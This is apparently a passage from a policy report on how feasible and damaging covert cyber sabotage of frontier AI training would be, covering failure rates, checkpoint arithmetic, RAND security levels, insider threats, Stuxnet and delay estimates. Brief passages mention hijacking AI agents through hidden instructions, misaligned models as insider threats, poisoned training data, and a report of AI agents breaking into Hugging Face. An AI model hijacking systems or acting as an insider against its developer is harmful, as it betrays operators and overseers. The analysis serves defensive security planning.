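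The attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim. This is plausible in a cloud where customers share chips, but a frontier developer has little reason to share its training cluster with outsiders. An attacker who could already run programs there would probably have simpler ways to do damage.

### Cluster software, code and checkpoints

Cluster software divides the work among the chips, moves data between them and saves checkpoints. An intruder who tampered with it could crash a training run or slow it down. The chips exchange results at every step, so one slow server can hold up all the others.

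*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster software company Lablup, describes problems that arose without sabotage on a cluster of 504 GPUs used to train a model with 102 billion parameters. When the engineers expanded training from 16 servers to 60, the speed fell by about a fifth until they retuned the software. A conflict over access to stored data once made a run take more than eight hours to start. Another storage problem never appeared in tests on two to four servers, and five organizations had to pool their monitoring data to find the cause.

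A planted fault with similar effects could pass for an ordinary bug, at least for a while. But the engineers found and fixed these problems, and they could fix a planted one the same way unless the intruder could put it back.

Deleting code and checkpoints is a much blunter attack, because the run stops and the developer soon knows why. If a recent copy survives out of the intruder's reach, the developer loses only the work done since that copy was made, plus the time needed to remove the intruder and rebuild the systems. If no copy survives, the developer has to restart the run from the beginning, though the engineers would still know how they had built the model, which should make the second attempt easier. Backups cost little compared with a training run, so a careful developer can make this attack far less damaging.

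### Power and cooling

An attack on the control systems for power or cooling would stop the machines that train an AI model without altering the model itself. In *AI Sovereignty*, a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how a country's AI capability depends on its physical equipment. They add up computing power from individual server cabinets to data centers to a national total. A country needs more chips, electricity and water to expand that total, and it also needs data and skilled workers to train new frontier models.

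In the model, growing demand for AI uses up a resource, the shortage prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. The delays differ between resources, so a country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity or water to use them. Its rival faces the same limits, and each country can try to expand its own resources or damage the other's. An attacker would therefore do the most harm by targeting resources that are already scarce and slow to replace.

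Help Net Security, summarizing the study, reports that an Indiana data center used by Amazon and Anthropic draws about 751 megawatts. A rack of AI servers draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts. If the cooling fails, the servers have to slow down or shut off to keep the chips from overheating.

A power or cooling failure would be obvious almost immediately. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's monitoring system detects an overheated GPU in about 10 seconds. Engineers could restart the run from a checkpoint once power and cooling were back, but replacing damaged equipment would take longer. Help Net Security says, however, that cyberattacks of this sort leave less evidence of who was responsible than physical strikes do.

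Clancy and Naugle do not estimate how much computing power any particular attack would destroy. Their qualitative model maps causes and effects without calculating their size, and they leave poisoned data and tampering with the chip supply for later work. The data center attacks they describe were drone strikes, which do not show what hackers could do to cooling or power.

### How much cover do ordinary failures give?

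Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the unpredictability of training runs makes sabotage easier to hide. Failures are common. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which Lablup cites, counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Lablup's newer and much smaller cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or one every 78 hours. Adjusted for cluster size, the rates are similar, at roughly one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours for Meta and one per 39,000 for Lablup.

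At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour. Lablup cites a similar estimate by Erben and others. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that in a cluster of that size, the first failure of a network link would probably come within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

The cost of these failures depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Frequent saving takes time away from training, but infrequent saving means that each failure destroys more work. Let M be the mean time between failures, C the time needed to save a checkpoint, R the time needed to restart, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving uses up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work in every period M, and restarting costs another R. The total share of time lost is therefore about

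C/T + T/2M + R/M

Only the first two terms depend on T. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when T is the square root of 2CM.

If M is three hours, as it was for Llama 3, saving takes one minute, and restarting takes five, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. The developer then loses about 13 percent of its time even without sabotage. The table shows what happens if a saboteur adds failures and the developer adjusts the interval to match.

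| Number of failures | Mean time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 minutes | 19 minutes | 13% |
| 10 percent more | 164 minutes | 18 minutes | 14% |
| Twice as many | 90 minutes | 13 minutes | 20% |
| Ten times as many | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 61% |

The last figure is rough because the formula assumes that failures are far apart compared with the time it takes to save and restart. A fuller calculation, in which failures can happen at any time, gives a loss of about 47 percent. The run would then take between 1.6 and 2.2 times as long as normal.

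The developer could not overlook a tenfold increase, which would raise the number of failures from about eight a day to 80. Even a doubling would soon stand out. If failures are independent of one another, a cluster that averages 56 a week should rarely have more than 75, and a doubling would bring the total to 112. The engineers might blame a bad batch of hardware at first, but they would start looking for a cause. An extra 10 percent could pass for bad luck over a whole run, but the developer would lose less than one percent of its time. This kind of sabotage is therefore hard to hide unless the damage is small.

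Some clusters take longer to restart than the five minutes assumed in the example. When Lablup's system tried to restart failed jobs automatically, it succeeded in only four of 12 cases, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours. Even with the times in the example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose more than a third of its time to ordinary failures. Its owner would have to find faster ways to save and restart, which would also help after sabotage. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight such methods on the same cluster with the same schedule of artificial failures.

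Sabotage that slows machines down is harder to detect than sabotage that crashes them, because training jobs often run slowly anyway. Lablup cites a study by Wu and others in which slow components affected 59 percent of large training jobs, delaying those jobs by about 35 percent on average. A study by Lin and others (not the Rowhammer team) found that slow machines or uneven workloads wasted about 10 percent of all GPU time. On Lablup's own cluster, engineers noticed slow servers only when they compared the speed of different sessions.

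Sabotage could also be mistaken for accidental silent corruption, but such corruption is much rarer than crashes or slowdowns. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. These figures include only detected cases.

Engineers can stop sabotage without suspecting it, because they routinely take unreliable machines out of service. On Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the removals. The developer of BlueLM, a smaller language model, also excluded machines that had failed before. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), it cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. Sabotage would have been far easier to hide on the BlueLM cluster early on, before the engineers had dealt with the recurring faults and learned what normal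 operation looked like.

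## How hard is it for a state to break into an AI project?

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM partly on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. In a table of AI strategy problems, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. But most methods of sabotage require access, so how easy sabotage is depends a good deal on how well developers and suppliers keep intruders out.

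### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND. The team interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover. It also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) that would probably stop each group.

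RAND offered its levels as benchmarks, not as a formal standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out detailed draft rules for the top level. The examples in the last row of this table come from those rules.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, backup tools |
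| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connections, only approved code near the weights |

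The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they save their best efforts for a few targets. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an effort to the work of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, over several years and on a budget of up to $1 billion. A government that thought a rival's AI project threatened its survival would presumably make it one of those targets, so a developer worried about MAIM would need SL5.

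These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about the strongest, for example about whether states hold large stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND suspects it has underestimated the threat, partly because national security experts told the team that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but attackers are publicly known to have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

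RAND's estimates of whether an attack would work apply to a single operation, but a state can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a one-in-five chance of success, ten attempts would give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Later attempts may also take fewer resources, because a state can reuse tools and access it already has.

### Keeping thieves in and saboteurs out

RAND's scale covers only theft. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so SL4 limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte would take about three months, which gives the defenders time to notice. A limit on outgoing data would not stop a saboteur, who only has to send in a command to delete a checkpoint or alter a few lines of training code.

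Some advice for preventing theft conflicts with protecting against sabotage. RAND counts extra copies of sensitive data as a weakness, because a thief can look for the least protected one. But extra copies are also the cheapest safeguard against deletion. A developer worried about both theft and sabotage has to keep backups and guard each one as closely as the original.

An attacker is more likely to lose access to a network after sabotage than after spying. A spy who copies files can stay in a network for as long as nobody notices. Once engineers find damage and suspect an attack, they will look for the intruder and close the route it used.

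Many security measures help against both threats. At SL3, a developer frequently compares its systems with a known good configuration, which can reveal tampering, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. Thiergart and colleagues go further and explicitly aim to keep AI systems intact and running as well as secret. They would confine development and internal use of the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in enclaves, inner zones where machines run only code the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. An intruder who reached those machines would still have trouble running malicious code.

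Even disconnecting the network would not stop every attack. RAND lists digital access to disconnected networks among the methods available to attackers. The developer also has to bring in training data from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available screening insufficient if a sophisticated attacker has poisoned that data. They propose quarantining it for automated checks and human review while researchers look for better methods. Disconnecting the network also would not protect a public power plant that supplies the data center.

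The draft's building rules come from the American government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer chooses to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or sabotage as well.

### How secure are the leading developers?

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. These estimates suggest that leading developers had generally not reached SL3, the first level meant to withstand insiders.

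In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still had model weights on their laptops, but that this would probably become less common. SL2 requires developers to keep weights on servers, so a company that allowed weights on laptops would fail one of the scale's more basic requirements.

Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. That is sooner than Gekker and colleagues think possible.

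Hardware is one obstacle to keeping a state out. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect themselves even if an intruder controls the server, but memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor. Commercial chip makers also don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. They need years to add such features, so AI developers would have to ask for them well in advance.

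Another obstacle is that the security measures would hinder research. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and staff would move large amounts of data between facilities by carrying encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all support one of these protections, confidential computing. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area and can prove what code is running there. But current efforts focus on running finished models rather than on training, which a saboteur might most want to disrupt.

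On this evidence, a leading state that made breaking into a frontier AI project a top priority could probably succeed. Nobody outside government can easily test that conclusion. Companies hire "red teams" to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, but Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial red team can fully imitate the most capable states. A developer could therefore pass every commercial test without knowing whether it would withstand an attack by one of those states.

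### Insiders and suppliers

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Gekker and colleagues report that North Koreans have obtained IT jobs in the United States using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. They also cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

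These are examples of infiltration and theft, but a saboteur could use similar access. An engineer who is allowed to change training code could sabotage a project without breaking in or smuggling out anything bulky.

Commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. Investigators for a government security clearance also look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and an applicant who lies may face legal penalties. Thiergart and colleagues would divide staff into five tiers, with more thorough checks and monitoring for those with more access, and require two people to authorize critical operations. The two-person rule would help against a lone saboteur, but not against two working together. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

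Insiders can also give away what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a spy can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers it far harder to contain than model weights. A spy could also use this knowledge to prepare for sabotage, because corrupting a training run unnoticed requires knowing how the run works and what the engineers monitor.

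An attacker can also get in through suppliers, by tampering with equipment a developer buys or with outside code that its engineers build into their own. RAND expects a developer at SL3 to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Cloud companies are another possible route. OpenAI works with Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic with Amazon's, so sensitive information passes between companies and an attacker may be able to choose which one to target. But a large cloud provider can also make a developer safer by supplying basic protections that the developer might build badly itself.

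### What security experts would do first

*AI Security Priorities* began with a list of 60 possible projects and five interviews, for which the team had invited 30 people. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort required.

The team converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 5 counted as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10. It also counted existing efforts to do the same thing, and calculated

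cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The project with the highest importance score, 46.89, was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, for instance by committing to sanctions in advance. Sharing government threat intelligence with AI laboratories was just behind, at 46.75. Because the scale is so steep, a project's score depends mostly on how many people gave it a 5. The published average for deterrence fits nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Deterrence therefore seems to have come first because four people gave it the top rating. The experts disagreed about it more than they did about the average project.

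Deterrence did much worse on cost-effectiveness, and specifications for elite red teams came second on that measure. Gekker and colleagues want these teams to look for ways to sabotage important computing work as well as ways to steal weights. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and would benefit if developers took this advice. They disclosed the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

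Government-supported vetting of staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness. None of the 18 final priorities was specifically about supply chains, though supply chains come up in the discussions of auditing and security standards. The ranking is best read as advice from a small group of knowledgeable people, whom the team found largely through its professional networks.

### What AI adds to attack and defense

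AI can help both attackers and defenders. Gekker and colleagues say it speeds up the search for software flaws, lets attackers deceive more people at once and makes attacks faster. Defenders can use it to review code and spot unusual activity on a scale that human analysts could not manage. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly each adopts the tools.

The most capable states already have skilled hackers, so AI may help weaker attackers more. In a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a member of RAND's 2024 team predicts that AI models will empower attackers with few resources. If that is right, more governments could gain the means to break into an AI project, including some with no frontier project of their own to lose.

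AI developers also create new weaknesses when they use AI in their own work. Gekker and colleagues report that AI was writing about half of Google's new code by early 2026, and that current systems often produce insecure code. An attacker might also take control of an AI agent with access to internal systems by hiding instructions in something it reads. Thiergart and colleagues treat a compromised or misaligned model as an insider threat. Many of the defenses against foreign states would also help against this threat, but Thiergart and colleagues' first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

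In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach shows that intruders, including AI systems, can get into AI infrastructure. It is much weaker evidence that a state could ruin a training run, because an attacker inside a model-hosting company would still have to get into a frontier developer's training cluster and do damage that the developer could not quickly repair.

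### American and Chinese projects as targets

The United States and China both have the resources for large cyber campaigns. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and 2023 testimony by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures indicate scale, but they do not measure how well either country could break into an AI laboratory.

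Gekker and colleagues focus mainly on protecting American AI, and Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on American government rules, so their timetables for reaching each security level should not be applied to Chinese developers. RAND's list of attacks is more widely useful, because projects in both countries have employees whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit and suppliers it might compromise.

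Foreign-made parts could expose both American and Chinese projects. A Chinese project that trained on American-designed chips would have American companies in its supply chain, and American projects rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan. To break in through these parts, a government would still need the manufacturer's help, access to the factory or the shipment, or a flaw in the finished chip that it could exploit remotely.

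RAND also warns that model weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services conduct cyber or physical operations domestically. The threat in that case is the developer's own government, which might want to copy a model but would have little reason to sabotage the project. Close state control might make it harder for a foreign service to recruit employees or place its own agents inside the project, but RAND's framework does not measure that effect.

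## How much delay could sabotage cause?

Most of the evidence on how long sabotage can delay a program comes from nuclear and missile projects. States have attacked such projects with malware and, in Iraq, with bombs. The programs survived, and analysts still disagree about how long the attacks delayed them.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model for covert sabotage, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Political scientist Jon Lindsay calls Stuxnet the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across international borders. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel.

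An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, it closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant and took over the monitoring system so that the operators saw nothing wrong. The institute thinks this could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuge motors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*.

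Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the Stuxnet worm could have been responsible. IR-1 centrifuges fail at a rate of up to 10 percent a year anyway, so Iran lost about as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a bad year.

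Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to two years. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. Albright and colleagues took a middle position in early 2011. They judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium (quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, 2011). Hundreds of replacement machines had arrived at Natanz despite international sanctions.

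*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued that the evidence of any damage from Stuxnet was circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka relied on data from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as saying that growth might have been faster without the worm but that "there was no setback during that period". She thought Iran might even have benefited, because it protected its nuclear sites more carefully while the rest of the world believed the program was in trouble.

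Growth after the attack does not rule out a delay. The Cato Institute, another Washington think tank, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, but nobody knows how large it would have been without Stuxnet. Data from the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) are also ambiguous. In October 2011 the plant got about as much enriched uranium from a given amount of gas as in the summer of 2009, shortly before the attack. So the worm had done no lasting harm to efficiency, but Iran had not achieved a lasting improvement in two years either.

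The loss of 1,000 centrifuges also reduced Iran's reserves. According to the Iran Times, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran might have had enough material to build only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had already deployed 9,000, and about 1,000 more had broken in ordinary use. That left material for 2,000 to 5,000 spares, and replacing the machines Stuxnet destroyed took 1,000 of them. Iran could replace that many quickly once, but it could not have kept doing so for long.

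The evidence best supports a modest delay to the growth of enrichment capacity, probably of months. An estimate of two years is hard to reconcile with the plant's output, though officials may have known about effects that inspectors could not see. Barzashka also criticized the timing. According to Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme*, she thought a cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time if Iran had already been producing weapons-grade uranium, which it was not doing in 2009 or 2010.

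### The effort behind it

Stuxnet took years of planning and reconnaissance. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters between Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That figure covered more than Stuxnet, but it excluded the staff and equipment that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

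The attackers spent all this on a target with weak defenses. The Iranians used default passwords and had not patched publicly known software flaws. After the worm was discovered, security experts around the world analyzed it and provided fixes at no cost to Iran.

Lindsay argues that secrecy limited the damage. The attackers reduced the plant's efficiency when they might have caused a catastrophic breakdown, presumably because they feared discovery. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) includes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analyzed the worm, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that attackers do not need a state's resources to damage industrial equipment. He and Lindsay may both be right, because an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can skip much of the work. But victims who notice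 the damage can start repairing it at once.

### Malware that changed calculations

A more recent discovery is closer to sabotaging a training run. *fast16* (2026), a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, describes malware that could make engineering software give slightly wrong answers. The malware's main parts date from 2005.

The malware first spread to other Windows computers on the same network by exploiting weak passwords on shared folders. It checked each computer for 18 security products and normally did not install itself if it found one. It could then add a driver, a low-level program that starts with the computer. Whenever the computer loaded a program, the driver checked whether it was built with Intel's software tools and compared its code with 101 rules. If the code matched, the driver altered the copy in memory. One alteration inserted a routine that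 rescaled numbers in the program's calculations.

An engineer might catch such an error by repeating the calculation on a second computer. But the malware infected the whole facility, so the second computer was more likely to give the same wrong answer.

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more rules. The best matches were three programs for simulating crashes, buildings and the movement of water. One of them, LS-DYNA, appears in public reports about Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) calls it plausible that Iran was the target. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says the malware was probably American and used against Iran.

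SentinelLABS itself does not claim this. It has not identified all the programs the malware was looking for, and nobody has shown that a project got a wrong result or lost time. The discovery is good evidence that someone could build such a tool in 2005 and keep it secret. Someone uploaded part of it to a public malware-scanning site nearly a decade before the report, and the scanners still barely detect it.

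An AI developer could face the same problem with cross-checks. If engineers recompute part of a training step on spare chips that run the same compromised software, the two results may agree and both be wrong. But a large error would be harder to hide in AI training than in a simulated explosion, because developers can test a model every day while it trains, while engineers who simulate an explosion may not learn the true answer until they build something.

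### North Korea and Iraq

In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program three years earlier. Many of its missiles then failed, including most of the medium-range Musudans it tested in 2016. Outsiders could not tell how many of these failures sabotage caused, because new missiles often fail anyway. North Korea turned to other designs and successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites American cyber sabotage of North Korea as a precedent for sabotage between AI rivals, but the case provides no usable estimate of delay.

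Bombing did not end Iraq's nuclear program either. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the program, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also led Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons program. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

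An attack on an AI company could have a similar effect. If the government had left AI mostly to private firms, it might respond by giving them money, guards, electricity and priority access to chips. The attack would delay the project it hit but might speed up the country's program as a whole. The more the government was already doing, the less it could add in response.

### What an AI project could recover

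Iran had to build replacements for its broken centrifuges, but an AI developer whose training run has been corrupted may not need new equipment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the developer can go back to the last good checkpoint, even if it does not notice the damage immediately.

If sabotage disables one cluster, the developer may be able to rent another, although large clusters are seldom idle. Switching would take time because the developer would have to move its data and adapt its software to the new machines, as Lablup's engineers found when they expanded a run from 16 servers to 60. A company with several clusters could instead move its most important project to one doing less urgent work, which would delay that work.

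Physical damage would take longer to repair. The best chips are scarce, and only a few sites have enough for the largest training runs. A damaged site may also need new power equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take years.

China would probably find it harder than the United States to replace lost chips, because American export controls restrict its supply. Its position would be a little like Iran's, with a limited stock of spares and no certainty of getting more. American developers could buy replacements more easily, but they too would have to compete with other customers.

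MIRI doubts that malware could destroy enough hardware to stop a rival, since even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may differ between sites and belong to different organizations, and operators who saw an attack spreading could turn off the power. The comparison is imperfect because Stuxnet's designers were trying to avoid notice and perhaps could have broken more centrifuges. But an attack that destroyed chips quickly would alert operators sooner.

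The search for the cause can take longer than the repair. During the Stuxnet attack, Iranian officials did not know whether to blame bad parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage. They shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired some of the scientists. An AI developer that found an intruder in one project might likewise halt several others until it was satisfied that they were clean.

Barnett and Scher question whether repeated attacks could cause a long delay, because each side would strengthen its defenses and the number of usable methods could eventually fall to zero. New software and new employees create new openings, so attackers might not run out of methods. But a state could not assume that an attack that worked once would work again.

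### Calculating the delay

Suppose a training run should take 90 days, and an intruder starts corrupting it on day 20. The engineers discover this on day 80. If their last clean checkpoint dates from day 20, they have to repeat 60 days of training, and the run finishes on day 150. In general, the delay is

day of discovery − day of the last clean checkpoint

plus the time the engineers need to investigate and remove the intruder.

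They would therefore lose at most sixty days of work if they could identify the clean checkpoint. They might lose less if the corruption did little harm, as in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments, and they decided the model was good enough to repair. They would lose more if they had kept only recent checkpoints or could not tell when the corruption began, because they might have to start from scratch.

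If an attack disables 20 percent of the chips, the run continues at 80 percent of its normal speed, assuming that the engineers can spread the work evenly over the rest. The remaining training then takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long, so 60 days of work takes 75 days, a delay of 15 days. If replacement chips arrive after 30 days, the delay is 6 days, because it equals the share of chips lost multiplied by the time they are missing.

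The table gives the delay for several variations on this 90-day run, leaving out the time for investigation and repairs.

| What happens | Delay |
|---|---|
| Corruption starts on day 20 and engineers find it on day 25 | 5 days |
| Corruption starts on day 20 and engineers find it on day 80 | 60 days |
| The same, but no clean checkpoint survives | 80 days |
| Corruption starts on day 20 and engineers find it 60 days after the run ends | 130 days |
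| 20 percent of the chips fail with 60 days of work left, and no replacements arrive | 15 days |
| 20 percent of the chips fail with 60 days of work left, and replacements arrive after 30 days | 6 days |
| All the chips are out of action for 30 days | 30 days |

Sabotage causes the longest delays when it is discovered late, so an attacker gains most from corruption that is hard to notice. The corruption also has to be serious enough that a developer who finds it will discard the work. But corruption that goes unnoticed for months after a model's release probably has not made the model much worse, and the developer has been able to use it in the meantime. The 130-day figure is most realistic for a hidden backdoor, which could make a developer withdraw a model that had seemed to work well.

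An attacker would have to disable half of a project's chips for a year to delay it by six months through lost chips alone. No recorded cyberattack has come close to doing that to a large data center, though bombing or the loss of its power supply might.

### Delay compared with the American lead

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier estimated a gap of about six months. These estimates may be too low or too high for the most secret work, because outsiders can only compare models that companies have released.

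A 60-day delay would remove a little under a third of a seven-month lead. An attacker would need to cause three or four such delays that did not overlap to remove all of it. The attacker would also need to keep its own projects on schedule, because the gap would stay the same if both countries lost two months.

The figures apply to a single project, and the United States has several. Suppose three American companies would reach a given level of capability in 10, 11 and 13 months. Delaying the first by four months would set the country back by only one month, because the second company would still get there in month 11. Delaying the first two by four months each would set the country back by three months. A state that wanted to delay a rival's whole AI industry would have to break into several companies, or attack something they all depend on, such as a chip supplier.

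If an intelligence recursion is near, a short delay may matter much more. In the earlier example of a recursion that multiplies the pace of research by ten, by the time a follower six months behind started its own recursion, the leader would have made progress that previously took 60 months. A 60-day delay to the leader would cut this to 40 months. By Barzashka's point about timing, a state gains most by striking shortly before the decisive stage, when its rival has little time to make up the loss, but it would have to recognize that stage from the outside.

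The leader can also lose time by protecting itself. Delaney argues that even a successful defense against sabotage would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up. Some of the security measures that Thiergart and colleagues propose would slow research every day, whether or not anyone attacked. This delay is hard to measure, but it could exceed the delay from any single sabotage operation.

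### What exercises and forecasts add

In tabletop exercises, players act out a possible future as governments and companies. A MIRI essay by David Abecassis reports that in two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

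Abecassis calls this a limited sample. He does not report how many games he saw or how much the sabotage slowed each side. The organizers of such games usually decide whether an attack succeeds and how much damage it does, so the outcome partly reflects what they already believed. The games are better evidence of what players want to do. They suggest that people playing a worried government readily choose covert sabotage while continuing their own AI projects.

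Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities: 70 percent that China would expect to lose almost all its power, 60 percent that it would then act, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down. But he counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Read literally, the first two steps alone give a 42 percent chance of that much delay, whether or not the United States backs down.

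Both figures are one analyst's judgment, and he considers actions far beyond hacking, up to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics over a wide area. He thinks those could set AI back by years. For a cyber operation, the arithmetic suggests a delay of weeks or a few months, so his estimate should not be read as the likely effect of one.

### Training across many sites

Sabotage would cause less delay if developers could spread a training run over many places. This is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that reduces this traffic. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the groups then combine their changes. With eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times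 less data. It also still worked when some groups dropped out.

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on computers contributed from around the world. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The project shows that distributed training can work, but it was much smaller than a frontier training run, and a developer that moved its largest run to scattered sites might still lose speed or quality.

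Spreading a training run across several sites could make it much more resilient. A power loss at a run's only site stops all work, whereas losing one of five equal sites makes the rest of the run take 1.25 times as long. To cause much more delay, an attacker would have to hit several sites at once, which is harder and more likely to expose the operation.

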